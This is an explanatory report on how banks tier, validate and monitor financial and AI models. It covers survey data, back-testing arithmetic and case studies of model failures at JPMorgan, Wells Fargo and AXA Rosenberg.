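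According to the same slides, a model may look minor on its own, but firms that apply identical AI techniques across many portfolios or countries can face much higher materiality or complexity in total. SR 26-2 likewise asks banks to consider common data, assumptions and methods that could affect several models at once. This is a reason to rate the shared model as well as each use. If 200 low-tier tasks run on one foundation model, taking the highest tier among them would still give a low rating, so the bank has to add up what would stop or go wrong if that model failed. The same problem arises on a larger scale when many institutions share a supplier.

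Another weakness is that the people who supply the ratings often have an interest in the result. Model owners usually provide the facts for tiering, according to Kiritz and colleagues, and some firms do not require owners to attest that the facts are accurate. Under SS1/23, owners are accountable for getting the tier right, but a higher tier means more documents, more tests and perhaps a later launch. The bank can reduce this conflict by asking owners for facts instead of scores. An owner can report that a system affects 9,000 accounts and that no person reviews a freeze, and the model-risk team can turn those facts into scores.

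The PRA expects validators to reassess each model's tier independently when they validate it, but they validate low-tier models rarely, if at all. If an owner wrongly places a model in the bottom tier, the error may therefore go uncorrected the longest.

Tiers can also come to reflect how many systems the validators have time to test. Suppose 60 systems score at least 3.5 and the validators can test 25 a year. If managers raise the threshold until only 25 systems remain in Tier 1, the backlog disappears from the board's report but the risk stays the same. It would be better to keep the threshold, report that 35 systems are waiting, and let the board decide whether to hire validators, restrict the systems or accept the delay.

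Some adjustment is legitimate. Kiritz and colleagues found that a new scorecard often puts too many models in the top tier at first. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a tier with less than about 10% of all models is too narrow, and that a higher tier with more than 30–40% is too broad to help a bank set priorities. This makes sense for ranking models within one bank, but it is a poor guide to absolute danger. A payments company with ten systems that all move customers' money may be right to put all ten in Tier 1.

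Tiers are relative, so they are also hard to compare between institutions. A bank with $1 billion in assets will use lower exposure thresholds than one with $1 trillion, so the same label can describe very different amounts of harm. A register that many institutions report to therefore needs to record the underlying facts, such as the number of people affected, as well as the tier.

A correct tier can go out of date. Most firms re-rate models at least once a year, but staff can adopt an AI tool across a whole bank in much less time. The Prudential Regulation Authority has suggested that monitoring every six months may be too infrequent for AI models that adjust themselves. A bank can set automatic triggers for a new review, such as the number of affected customers reaching the next exposure band, staff starting to use the output for a new purpose, or someone removing a human check.

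If systems keep moving between tiers, their owners may stop taking the scheme seriously. One compromise is to raise a system's tier as soon as it meets a trigger and lower it only at the annual review.

### How British firms rated their AI in 2024

The best public figures on materiality come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms that it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. The firms rated the materiality of their own uses of AI:

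| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI uses | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| Uses of foundation models | 71% | 17% | 12% |

High-materiality uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. The lower ratings for foundation models are plausible for 2024, when many firms were probably trying them on internal tasks first. The ratings may also reflect a habit of rating each task separately.

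These percentages are weak evidence of how much AI mattered. The Bank of England suggested what a materiality rating could include, but firms rated their own uses, and the published results do not show whether anyone checked the ratings. In the same survey, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partially understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. A firm can count the customers a system affects without understanding the system, but judging how it might fail is harder. The percentages also count uses, so a firm with 50 minor tools affects the split more than a firm with one critical system.

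The figures are now two years old. At that time, the median firm had 9 uses of AI and expected 21 within three years. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, reports that the Bank of England and FCA kept a new survey open until 31 July 2026 and that results were expected by the end of the year. The survey covers both generative and agentic AI, so it should show whether firms rate systems that act on their own as more material than systems that only draft. The share of high ratings will be hard to interpret without an independent check on them.

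### Testing a tiering scheme

A bank can test a scheme by changing the weights and seeing which systems move. Here are four systems under the original weights and under equal weights of 0.25, with scores in the order exposure, purpose, complexity and replacement:

| System | Scores | Original weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account freezing, one portfolio | 1, 5, 5, 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 (Tier 1) |
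| Call routing for all customers | 5, 2, 3, 3 | 3.6 (Tier 1) | 3.25 |
| Loan-loss estimates | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 (Tier 1) | 4.5 (Tier 1) |
| Personal-loan credit score | 2, 4, 2, 3 | 2.6 | 2.75 |

Under both sets of weights, loan-loss estimates are in Tier 1 and the credit score is not. Account freezing and call routing swap places when the weights change. Neither set is objectively correct, so a person should decide those two cases and record the reason. If a modest change in weights moves a large share of the inventory to different tiers, the bank should rely less on the materiality score and more on overrides.

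Changing the weights cannot reveal factual errors in the entries. To find these errors, a second person can re-rate a sample of systems without seeing the original tier or the owner's answers. This person should check usage records and talk to the people who act on the output, since a rater who relies on the owner's questionnaire will repeat its mistakes.

Suppose the two ratings agree for 40 out of 50 systems, or 80%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, because most systems are in the low tier. If two people assigned tiers at random in the proportions that British firms reported, they would agree 46% of the time (0.62² + 0.22² + 0.16²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. Here it is (0.80 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 0.63, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

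The direction of the ten disagreements is just as important. If each direction were equally likely, the owner would choose the lower tier in nine or more of them only about once in 93 tries. So if the owner did choose the lower tier in nine, honest confusion is an unlikely explanation, and the bank would have good reason to stop accepting owners' ratings.

The most direct test of a tiering scheme is to compare its tiers with later incidents. Suppose a bank has 500 systems, with 310 in the low tier, 110 in the medium tier and 80 in the high tier. Over three years it has twelve serious incidents, six in high-tier systems, three in medium and three in low. A high-tier system was therefore almost eight times as likely as a low-tier one to have a serious incident (7.5% against about 1%), so the scheme has sorted systems to some extent. Each of the three low-tier incidents deserves a review, because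 the system's owner may have given the wrong facts, its use may have grown, or the scheme may lack a factor that mattered.

This comparison can mislead. Staff watch high-tier systems more closely and so notice more of their failures, which makes the scheme look better than it is. Validation may also have prevented some high-tier incidents, which would make the scheme look worse than it is. The bank has to use the tier each system had on the day before the incident, since staff will often raise it afterwards, so the inventory must keep old tiers with their dates. With only twelve incidents, one or two cases could change the picture. Banks that pooled their incident records could learn more, though they would first have to agree on what counts as serious.

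### How little checking a low tier can get

Proportionality means matching effort to risk. For example, SR 26-2 lets banks do little more than monitor immaterial models, and under SS1/23, smaller firms with simpler models can use simpler criteria for their tiers. According to Tan, MAS found strong support for a proportionate approach when it consulted on its guidelines.

Checking everything equally can backfire. Kiritz and colleagues describe a firm whose validators held every model to one high standard. Validations ran late and held up the business. To reduce the load, the model-risk team tried to exclude all non-statistical models, which led to serious supervisory issues over models used for stress tests and detecting money laundering. Kiritz and colleagues suspect that staff also left low-risk models off the list to avoid the burden, and they have heard of firms that made the opposite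 mistake, failing to test simple but very risky models and facing severe regulatory problems.

Suppose a full validation costs $20,000 and each of the 310 low-tier systems has a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 error. Validating all of them would cost $6.2 million, while the expected loss is only $155,000 a year. It is therefore reasonable to leave these systems without a full validation, provided that their tiers are right.

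But suppose 15 of the 310 belong in Tier 1, and each of those has a 1% chance a year of causing a $20 million loss. Their combined expected loss is $3 million a year, about twenty times the expected loss of the whole low tier if every rating were right. Checking a rating takes far less work than validating a system. At $1,000 each, the bank could check all 310 ratings for $310,000, then spend another $300,000 to validate the 15 misrated systems.

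These figures are invented, and a bank should substitute its own. The conclusion holds across a wide range of figures, because checking a rating costs little and the losses from a system placed in the wrong tier can be very large. It weakens if the low-tier systems share a foundation model or a data source, since their small errors could then happen at the same time.

A bank that cannot check every rating can check a random sample each year. If it checks 60 of the 310 low-tier systems and finds none misplaced, up to about 13 could still be misplaced, at 95% confidence. Checking a different 60 the next year can lower that number. The bank should also check every low-tier system that can act without a person's approval or that is used in an essential function, because a wrong rating there would do the most damage.

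## Checking the important systems independently

Once a bank has tiered its systems correctly, its validators can spend most of their time on the top-tier systems. Their work is easiest to follow with a model whose predictions staff can compare with results every day, such as a value-at-risk model, which estimates trading losses. If a 99% one-day value-at-risk model gives a figure of $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred.

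### Validating a trading-loss model

Suppose a bond desk has built such a model. The model applies the market movements of each of the past 500 days to the bonds the desk holds today, then reports the loss that only five of the 500 hypothetical results exceed.

The validators first check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits its purpose. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two US agencies include the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests in this step. Here the validators would ask whether the 500 days include a bad market, because a model that replays history cannot produce a loss worse than the worst day it replays. They would also ask what prices the desk uses for bonds that rarely trade. If it uses government-bond prices because it has no daily prices for these bonds, the model will miss losses that occur when a company gets into trouble.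 The validators then rebuild part of the calculation from the documentation. If their figures differ from the desk's, either the documentation or the code is wrong.

The next step is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what happened. Developers often hold back part of their data for this test. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned firms in 2025 that testing on held-back data can miss a serious fault, because if the whole sample differs from the customers or markets the model will be used on, the held-back part does too. Validators therefore need results from a later period or a different source. For a trading model, they can compare each day's estimate with that day's profit or loss, which is called back-testing.

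The validators write up their findings, rank them by severity, and send them to the committee that approves models. For the bond desk, the result might look like this:

| Finding | Severity | What the committee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Government-bond prices stand in for rarely traded bonds | High | Add 20% to every estimate now; find better data within six months |
| No test against a severe market fall | Medium | Run one within three months |
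| Documentation omits a data feed | Low | Correct it by the next annual review |

The committee's decision is a conditional approval. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, distinguishes two kinds of condition in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). An obligation lets the bank keep using the model but sets a deadline for fixing a fault. A limitation restricts the model's use or changes its results until the bank fixes the fault. Severe faults usually need both, as in the first row of the table.

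The extra 20% is an overlay, an adjustment people make to a model's output to allow for a known weakness. It turns an estimate of $10 million into $12 million. An overlay is quick to apply, but it depends on judgment, so it needs an owner, a written reason and an expiry date, and it has to be visible. European rules require banks to add a margin to their default estimates where data or methods are deficient. For loans to households and small businesses, the ECB found an explicit margin in only about 40% of the cases it examined. In about half, the bank said its estimates were already conservative enough, which is much harder for a validator to test.

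### Who counts as independent

Most banks try to secure independence through reporting lines. In the 2026 ProSight survey, 89% of institutions had their model-risk team report to an independent control group such as the risk department. The US agencies now put less weight on reporting lines. They write in SR 26-2 that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organizes its risk function.

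The change makes checking harder for outsiders, who can check an organization chart more easily than the quality of a review. But the chart alone proves little. The ECB found that validation teams often lacked adequate tests and numerical thresholds, particularly for back-testing and for cases where staff overrode the model. A better check is to ask whether the person who signed the report built any part of the system, whether their pay or promotion depends on its approval, and whether they designed the fix for an earlier fault. The last is easy to miss. If a validator chooses the replacement price data for the bond desk's model, they will be reviewing their own choice at the next validation.

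A small institution may have nobody suitable and need to hire an outside firm. The risk department or a board committee should choose and pay that firm, because a consultant who hopes for more work from the model's owner has a reason to be lenient. The same caution applies to a supplier's own certificate, where one exists. Almost half of ProSight's respondents said that no more than 10% of their model vendors provide evidence of independent validation.

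Internal auditors check that this process works, but their independence may also be at risk. Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers fear US authorities are using auditors in place of supervisors.

### When the business cannot wait

When a bank launches an urgently needed model before validation is finished, the US agencies expect the bank to tighten limits and monitoring and to tell the people affected about the model's limitations.

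Suppose the bond desk wants to trade a new type of bond next week, but full validation of the model will take three months. The committee could allow trading at a quarter of the normal limit while staff compare the model's results with those of a simpler one every day. A validator can also spend two days checking that the data are right and the code matches its description, which will catch the crudest errors.

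The permission should end automatically after three months unless the committee renews it. Without that rule, a temporary exception can easily become permanent, because the model appears to work and the desk has no reason to ask for the check. The board should see how many exceptions are open and how old they are. JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses in 2012, discussed in the next section, followed the hurried approval of a new value-at-risk model.

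### What a year of trading results can show

A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed a correct 99% model's estimate on an average of 2.5 of them. These days are called exceedances. Under the Basel Committee's long-standing test, a bank faces no penalty for up to four exceedances in a year.

The chance of passing follows from the binomial formula. If the true probability of an exceedance on any day is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* in 250 days is C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days from 250. Adding the results for *k* = 0 to 4 gives:

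| Share of days the model really covers | Average exceedances a year | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% |

A model that actually covers 98% of days has twice as many exceedances as it should, yet it passes in 44% of years, while a correct model fails in 11% of years by chance. A stricter threshold would catch more inaccurate models but also reject more correct ones. If the bank accepted no more than two exceedances, the 98% model would pass only 12% of the time, but the correct model would fail 46% of the time.

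More data would help. Over four years, or 1,000 days, a bank could accept up to 14 exceedances. The correct model would then fail about 8% of the time, and the 98% model would pass about 10% of the time. But by then the desk has probably changed what it trades, and perhaps the model too, so the early results may be weak evidence about the current model.

The count also ignores size and timing. Four losses of $11 million and four of $60 million give the same score against an estimate of $10 million. Four exceedances in a single week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn. The formula assumes that days are independent, which is least true in a crisis. Validators should therefore look at the size and timing of the losses as well as the number.

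### Borrowers who almost never default

Trading models are easier to check than models that predict defaults, because they produce a result every day. Suppose a bank lends to 200 top-rated companies, and its model gives each a 0.05% chance of defaulting in a year. The bank should expect one default in ten years. If the true rate is twice as high, it should expect two, but there is a 41% chance that it will see one or none.

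Ten years without a default among 200 borrowers, or 2,000 company-years, would still be consistent at 95% confidence with a true default rate of 0.15%, three times the model's figure. To distinguish a rate of 0.05% from 0.1% as reliably as four years of trading results distinguish the 99% model from the 98% one, the bank would need enough data to expect ten defaults, which would take a century with 200 borrowers. Defaults also tend to come together in recessions, so real data contain less information than this calculation assumes.

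Banks make up for the shortage with outside data and expert judgment. The ECB examined models for such portfolios and found that some banks had trouble getting representative data. In 96% of these investigations, it recorded at least one severe finding on the estimates of default or the resulting loss.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to stop banks from using their own models for some of these loans. *Banks reject Basel's IRB data shortage claim* (Alexander, 2016) reports the industry's reply that internal models remained more accurate than the standard formulas that would replace them. That may be true, but the same shortage of defaults makes it hard to demonstrate. The final Basel rules no longer let banks use their own estimates of losses after default for some of these portfolios.

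The arithmetic applies to any system whose serious failures are rare. If a hospital has used a dosing tool 2,000 times without a dangerous error, it can rule out an error rate above about 0.15%, but not a rate of 0.1%. For such systems, validators have to rely more on deliberately difficult tests and on limits to what the systems can do by themselves.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A validation report describes a model as it was when tested, and monitoring is supposed to show when that description is no longer accurate. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that firms often based monitoring frequency on a model's tier but generally did not write numerical limits into their policies. Without such limits, staff can watch performance decline for months without anyone being required to act.

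The regulator's doubt about six-monthly monitoring makes sense for a model that updates itself. Suppose a lending model updates every week, and each update raises the share of applicants it refuses by 0.2 percentage points. No single change looks material, but after 26 weeks the refusal rate has risen by 5.2 points. The Prudential Regulation Authority suggests that firms track the total of these changes and set measurable triggers for a new validation. It also warns that some AI models may deteriorate too abruptly for staff to repair them in time. For those, it wants firms to consider a pre-approved fallback model and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.

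Many banks are not ready for this. *Model Risk Benchmarking* reports that written fallback plans are often missing and that even some large lenders handle breaches of a model's limits ad hoc. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) covers a survey of 230 US banking professionals by the software company Wolters Kluwer. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34% chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The 72% in the headline is the sum of these figures and overstates the finding, since a bank can have a kill switch and still consider it a weak point.

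Switching a system off can also cause harm. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, told American Banker that stopping an AI system in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with no fallback, is itself an incident. Meghji recommends first slowing the system down, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it. Staff need to know beforehand who can order each stage and what should prompt it.

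Only 40% of institutions in the ProSight survey would pause a model over a severe finding until they had fixed the problem. One reason may be that some banks need the model every day and have no tested fallback. For them, running the model with an overlay and tighter limits may be safer than having no model. A bank with a tested fallback could pause the model and use the fallback during the repair.

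### How often banks validate, and with how many people

Surveys distinguish between an annual review, in which staff check that a model still works as intended, and a full validation, which repeats the deeper tests.

| | RMA, 2024 | ProSight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review top-tier models every year | More than 90% | More than 75% |
| Fully validate top-tier models at least every two years | About 75% | About 75% |
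| Lowest tier | Just over half validate every five years | About 30% never validate |

The two groups of respondents differ, so the apparent fall in annual reviews may not be real. Almost 90% of RMA's respondents had discovered problems through reviews, and 68% said that a review had sometimes led to an immediate validation.

Banks commonly complain that they have too few validators. Those with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people on internal validation in 2024 and wanted 18 more. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two model developers per validator at 53 firms. By 2026, ProSight's respondents at banks of all sizes said they had fewer staff than they wanted. The work is also growing. Every bank in Moody's 2026 survey of 79 model-risk leaders, published in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*,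 reported having more models than two years earlier. Moody's sells software for managing models, but *Model Risk Benchmarking* similarly found that teams were taking on more AI work without more resources.

AI gets the least checking. In ProSight's survey, 42% of respondents never validate the systems on their separate AI inventory, and another 38% do so only sometimes. The usual control is human review of the output, which 71% of institutions use. Only 10% measure how often a system makes things up. Reviewers can catch obvious mistakes, but their review does not show how often the system is wrong or how many errors they miss. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that few banks formally evaluate whether this review works.

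### What the ECB found when it inspected approved models

The ECB's targeted review is stronger evidence than surveys, which record what banks say they do, because inspectors went into banks and examined models already used to calculate capital. They carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, 161 covered credit risk, 31 covered market risk and eight covered counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay.

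The ECB recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them severe. About 60% of the market-risk investigations had at least one severe finding on value-at-risk methods. The ECB prepared 253 formal decisions, 74% of which included at least one limitation.

It estimated that these limitations, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total that the inspected models covered. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, scaled by risk, and they determine how much capital the bank needs. At a capital requirement of 10%, this increase would mean €27.5 billion more capital.

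These banks already had validators, and supervisors had already approved the models. The ECB also found weaknesses in the validators' work. Every counterparty-risk investigation produced at least one finding on validation and governance. In a separate review of general practices at 55 banks, there were more formal findings on internal validation than on any other subject.

The ECB chose the most material credit models and the topics where it expected problems, so the results do not describe the average model. It also attributed some findings to past differences in how national supervisors read the rules, and it concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to the fixes. Even so, outside inspectors with a common method found many problems that the banks' own checks had missed or failed to correct.

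### Whether approved models understated risk

A bank that uses its own model to calculate capital saves money when the model understates risk, though the error can be honest. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether this incentive affected German banks after 2007, when new rules let them use their own estimates of default risk.

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so a company could have loans from two large banks, one with an approved model for its portfolio and the other still waiting. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. For the same company in the same year, estimates under approved models were 22–29% lower than estimates under models still awaiting approval. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated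 that required capital on these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher had it reflected actual default rates.

Surprise at the financial crisis is unlikely to explain the understatement of risk, because in the same banks, estimates that did not affect capital showed no downward bias. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under approved models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. The understatement was larger at banks that were short of capital. The evidence concerns one country and ends in 2012, and it does not show that any individual set out to deceive.

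Validators should pay attention to how the bias arose. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates for existing borrowers when their loans moved to the new rules, so a check for altered figures would have found nothing. The gap was widest in loans issued after the reform. The models became less reliable once money depended on their results, so validation done before the reform could not have detected the problem.

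Two American studies also suggest that banks understate risk when they have less capital. Plosser and Santos (2014) found that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates than other banks for the same shared loans. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk more often in the following quarter. Both studies support comparing results across institutions, since the bias is hard to see from inside one bank.

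### Whether banks check too much

Banks object to the amount of checking. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, part of Risk.net's 2026 benchmarking series, they complain of spending scarce resources on models of limited importance. An older Risk.net article, *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, quotes a complaint about "a tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance". Judging by the headline *After bruising EU model review, banks ask "Why bother?"*, some banks wondered after the ECB's review whether having their own models was worth the trouble.

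On the other side, a Risk.net commentary, *For EU banks, there can be no 'back to normal'*, argues that the ECB's review revealed how far many banks had distorted, obscured or underestimated their risk. The complaint about paperwork has some merit, since many of the ECB's obligations required banks to document and justify their methods better, but a 12% rise in risk-weighted assets is a substantive change.

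The complaint about low-risk models is harder to dismiss, and the ECB's results do not address it, because for credit risk the inspectors looked only at the most important models. Whether the complaint is justified depends largely on how long a low-tier validation takes. Take the earlier inventory of 500 systems, with 80 in the high tier, 110 in the medium tier and 310 in the low tier. If the bank validates them every two, three and five years respectively, it carries out about 139 validations a year, of which 62 (45%) are in the low tier. If every validation takes equal effort, the complaint is justified.

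But suppose a high-tier validation takes 12 weeks of one person's time, a medium one six weeks and a low one two. Low-tier validations then take 124 of 824 weeks, or 15%. Dropping them would free enough time for about ten more high-tier validations a year, but the bank would lose its most regular chance to notice that a system is in the wrong tier.

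## Four failures at financial firms

Errors in financial models usually stay private, but in a few cases a large loss or an enforcement action has made the details public. Four of these cases show how a firm can fail at listing a system, tiering it, validating it, or acting on the result.

### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In 2012 the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The case became known as the "London Whale" because the traders' positions were so large that they moved world markets. The main official account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which also quotes the report of the bank's task force.

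The office had a limit of $95 million on its 95% value-at-risk, the daily loss it should exceed on about five trading days in 100. On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed the office over this limit and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Staff had told them that a new model would soon reduce the office's value-at-risk by 44%.

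The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it from 27 January. The reduction in the office's value-at-risk that day was even larger, from $132 million under the old model to $66 million under the new one.

In 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio on the trading side, asked Patrick Hagan, the office's senior quantitative analyst, for the new value-at-risk model. Hagan had never designed one. The bank had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and in December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent the head of the office a plan to reduce them by $13 billion, more than half of it by changing models. During the January breach, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

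The reviewers knew that staff calculated value-at-risk on spreadsheets and entered the data by hand, a process the reviewers called "error prone". They asked for plans to fix this and other faults, but nobody set deadlines and the office never completed the plans. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, yet the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results. They did only limited back-testing, because the office lacked the data for more.

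They also missed an arithmetic error. The model used daily percentage changes in certain default rates and correlations. The spreadsheet was supposed to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by the average of the two, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct change would be about 9.5% (0.2 divided by 2.1), but the spreadsheet would show about 4.8% (0.2 divided by 4.2).

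The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change it processed and therefore halved volatility, the typical size of those changes. Value-at-risk rises roughly in proportion to volatility, so the same error in every input would halve the final figure.

This error may explain only part of the drop from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's task force wrote that it "likely" muted volatility by a factor of two and lowered value-at-risk. The new model also had a different design and included a component that the reviewers had never approved. Hagan told Senate investigators that the new model generally gave results about 20% below the old model's, while the bank's data showed a gap of 30–50%.

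### How the wrong figure led to the loss

The new model effectively removed a limit on the trades that lost the money. Staff had proposed lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million when the model started, but nobody lowered it. The reported figure was $66 million, so the traders had room to increase their positions. The portfolio's net size rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 6 April the new model showed $68 million, while the old one would have shown $192 million, twice the limit. The bank returned to the old model in May. It had first told investors that the quarter's average was $67 million and later corrected it to $129 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*.

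A second measure, the bank's comprehensive risk measure, estimated what the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. The estimate rose from $2.0 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February, but technical problems delayed the results until early March. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, wrote that the numbers "look like garbage". The team that ran the measure attributed most of the increase to $33 billion of new positions. The February estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck, because the measure describes an extreme case and is not a forecast. But the results were available before the traders made the very large trades of late March, early enough to be a useful warning.

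The bank and the Senate investigators agree on most of these facts but not on the motive for changing the model. The bank said it had planned the change for more than a year, wanted to meet new international capital rules, and believed that the old model overstated risk. The last claim has some support. Losses should exceed a 95% estimate on 12 or 13 days a year, and Hagan said the bank's losses had not exceeded the old model's estimate once in the previous year. If days were independent, a correct model would go a whole year without an excess loss about three times in a million. But one calm year is weak evidence of how the old model would perform in a bad one, and it does not show that the new model was right.

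The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the traders wanted quick approval of the new model in January to end the breach and take more risk. The bank denied that it changed the model to give them more room, though its task force found "some evidence" that pressure had sped up the review. Dimon told Congress that the new model let the traders take more risk. The unchanged limit is evidence against the bank's denial. If the old model had overstated risk, the limit that went with it was also too high, and a bank interested only in accuracy would have lowered the limit along with the risk estimate.

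The main failure was that the bank approved the model subject to repairs that nobody enforced, even though the validation, though weak, had found enough to justify a delay. Listing the model in an inventory was not the problem, because the reviewers already had the model to examine. The OCC, the outside supervisor, received copies of the bank's emails about the change but asked no questions at the time.

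The Subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate models that substantially lower reported risk. That check would have flagged this model on its first day, even if no one had known about the formula.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification calculator

Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to decide which customers facing foreclosure qualified for a mortgage modification, a change to easier terms that may let them keep their homes. The tool overstated attorneys' fees in some cases, so the bank refused customers who qualified.

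When the bank first disclosed the error in August 2018, it said it had refused about 625 customers and foreclosed on 400 of them. It set aside $8 million to compensate them (Fortune, 2018). In November it raised the figures to 870 refusals and about 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018).

Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* quotes the dates from the bank's November filing. The first error affected accounts in foreclosure between 13 April 2010 and 2 October 2015, when the bank corrected it. A wider review then found related errors affecting accounts from 15 March 2010 until 30 April 2018, when new controls began, more than two and a half years after the first correction.

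An error of this kind causes most of its harm near a threshold. Suppose a rule allows help only if the customer owes no more than $200,000 including fees. A customer who owes $198,000 plus $1,500 in fees qualifies, but if the tool puts the fees at $3,000, the total comes to $201,000 and the customer appears not to qualify. A tester who tried ten typical cases, all far from the threshold, would see only correct decisions and could miss the error.

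The number of homes lost because of the error is uncertain. About 63% of the customers wrongly refused a modification lost their homes, but some might have fallen behind again even with one. The bank maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). That is a fair objection to attributing all 545 lost homes to the tool, but it does not excuse refusing people who qualified.

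None of the four definitions compared earlier clearly covers such a tool. Under SR 11-7, which applied for most of the period, coverage depends on whether the fee figure was an estimate based on assumptions or an entry in a table. The PRA's advice on controls for tools that are not models comes closest to a useful answer, but it dates from 2023 and applies to British firms, so it could not have helped here.

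The bank therefore most likely failed to list the tool. But listing it would not have been enough if the bank had ranked tools by its own potential losses. The $8 million it first set aside was about 0.1% of its $6.0 billion profit for the third quarter of 2018 (Wells Fargo, *Form 10-Q*, 2018). That would put the tool in the bottom tier, while a ranking by potential harm to customers would put it in the top tier.

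The bank's count of people affected also has to include everyone whose case the tool decides, including those it handles correctly, because the 870 wrong refusals alone fall short of the 1,000 people suggested earlier as a threshold for Tier 1.

### AXA Rosenberg's concealed coding error

AXA Rosenberg was an investment manager that chose shares for large clients almost entirely by computer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, described what went wrong in two settled orders, *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) and *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). The firms and Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder and chairman, neither admitted nor denied the findings.

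The firm's system had three parts. One rated companies by their earnings and price. Another estimated risk, including "common factor" risks that affect many shares at once, such as a fall in the whole oil industry. The third, the optimizer, weighed the two sets of results and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 the firm began using a new version of the risk part. Two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some of the risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals. As a result, the optimizer gave common factor risks far too little weight.

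In a simplified example, a share has a risk of 20% from its own company and 15% from its industry, and the two are independent. The combined risk is √(20² + 15²) = 25%. If the industry figure is entered as 0.15 instead of 15, the calculated risk falls to √(20² + 0.15²), or about 20%. The optimizer then applies almost no penalty for buying many shares from one industry.

Clients complained about poor results and about portfolios too heavily invested in certain industries. The firm blamed the poor results partly on market volatility, which was easy to believe after the 2008 crisis, so the complaints did not lead directly to the discovery of the error.

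Nobody independent checked the programmers' code, and the firm's pre-launch simulations did not reveal the fault. A validator could probably have found it with a simple test, doubling the industry-risk figures and seeing whether the recommended portfolio changed. If it hardly changed, the optimizer was not using the figures properly.

An employee found the error in June 2009 while testing the next version and argued for fixing it at once. Rosenberg told the employees who knew to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the new version was ready. Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted staff had full access to the code, so few people could have found the error.

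The information came out slowly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Employee reports the error; Rosenberg orders silence |
| Early September 2009 | Staff admit the error to a London team that has been testing the system |
| 24 September 2009 | Investment committee authorizes the fix for US portfolios; some members do not know that it corrects an error |
| Early October 2009 | Rosenberg tells the board of having no knowledge of "significant" mistakes |
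| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | Firm tells SEC examiners on the day they arrive |
| 15 April 2010 | Firm tells clients |

The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and caused losses of $216.8 million, by an outside consultant's estimate. The firms agreed to repay that amount and to pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a bar from the industry.

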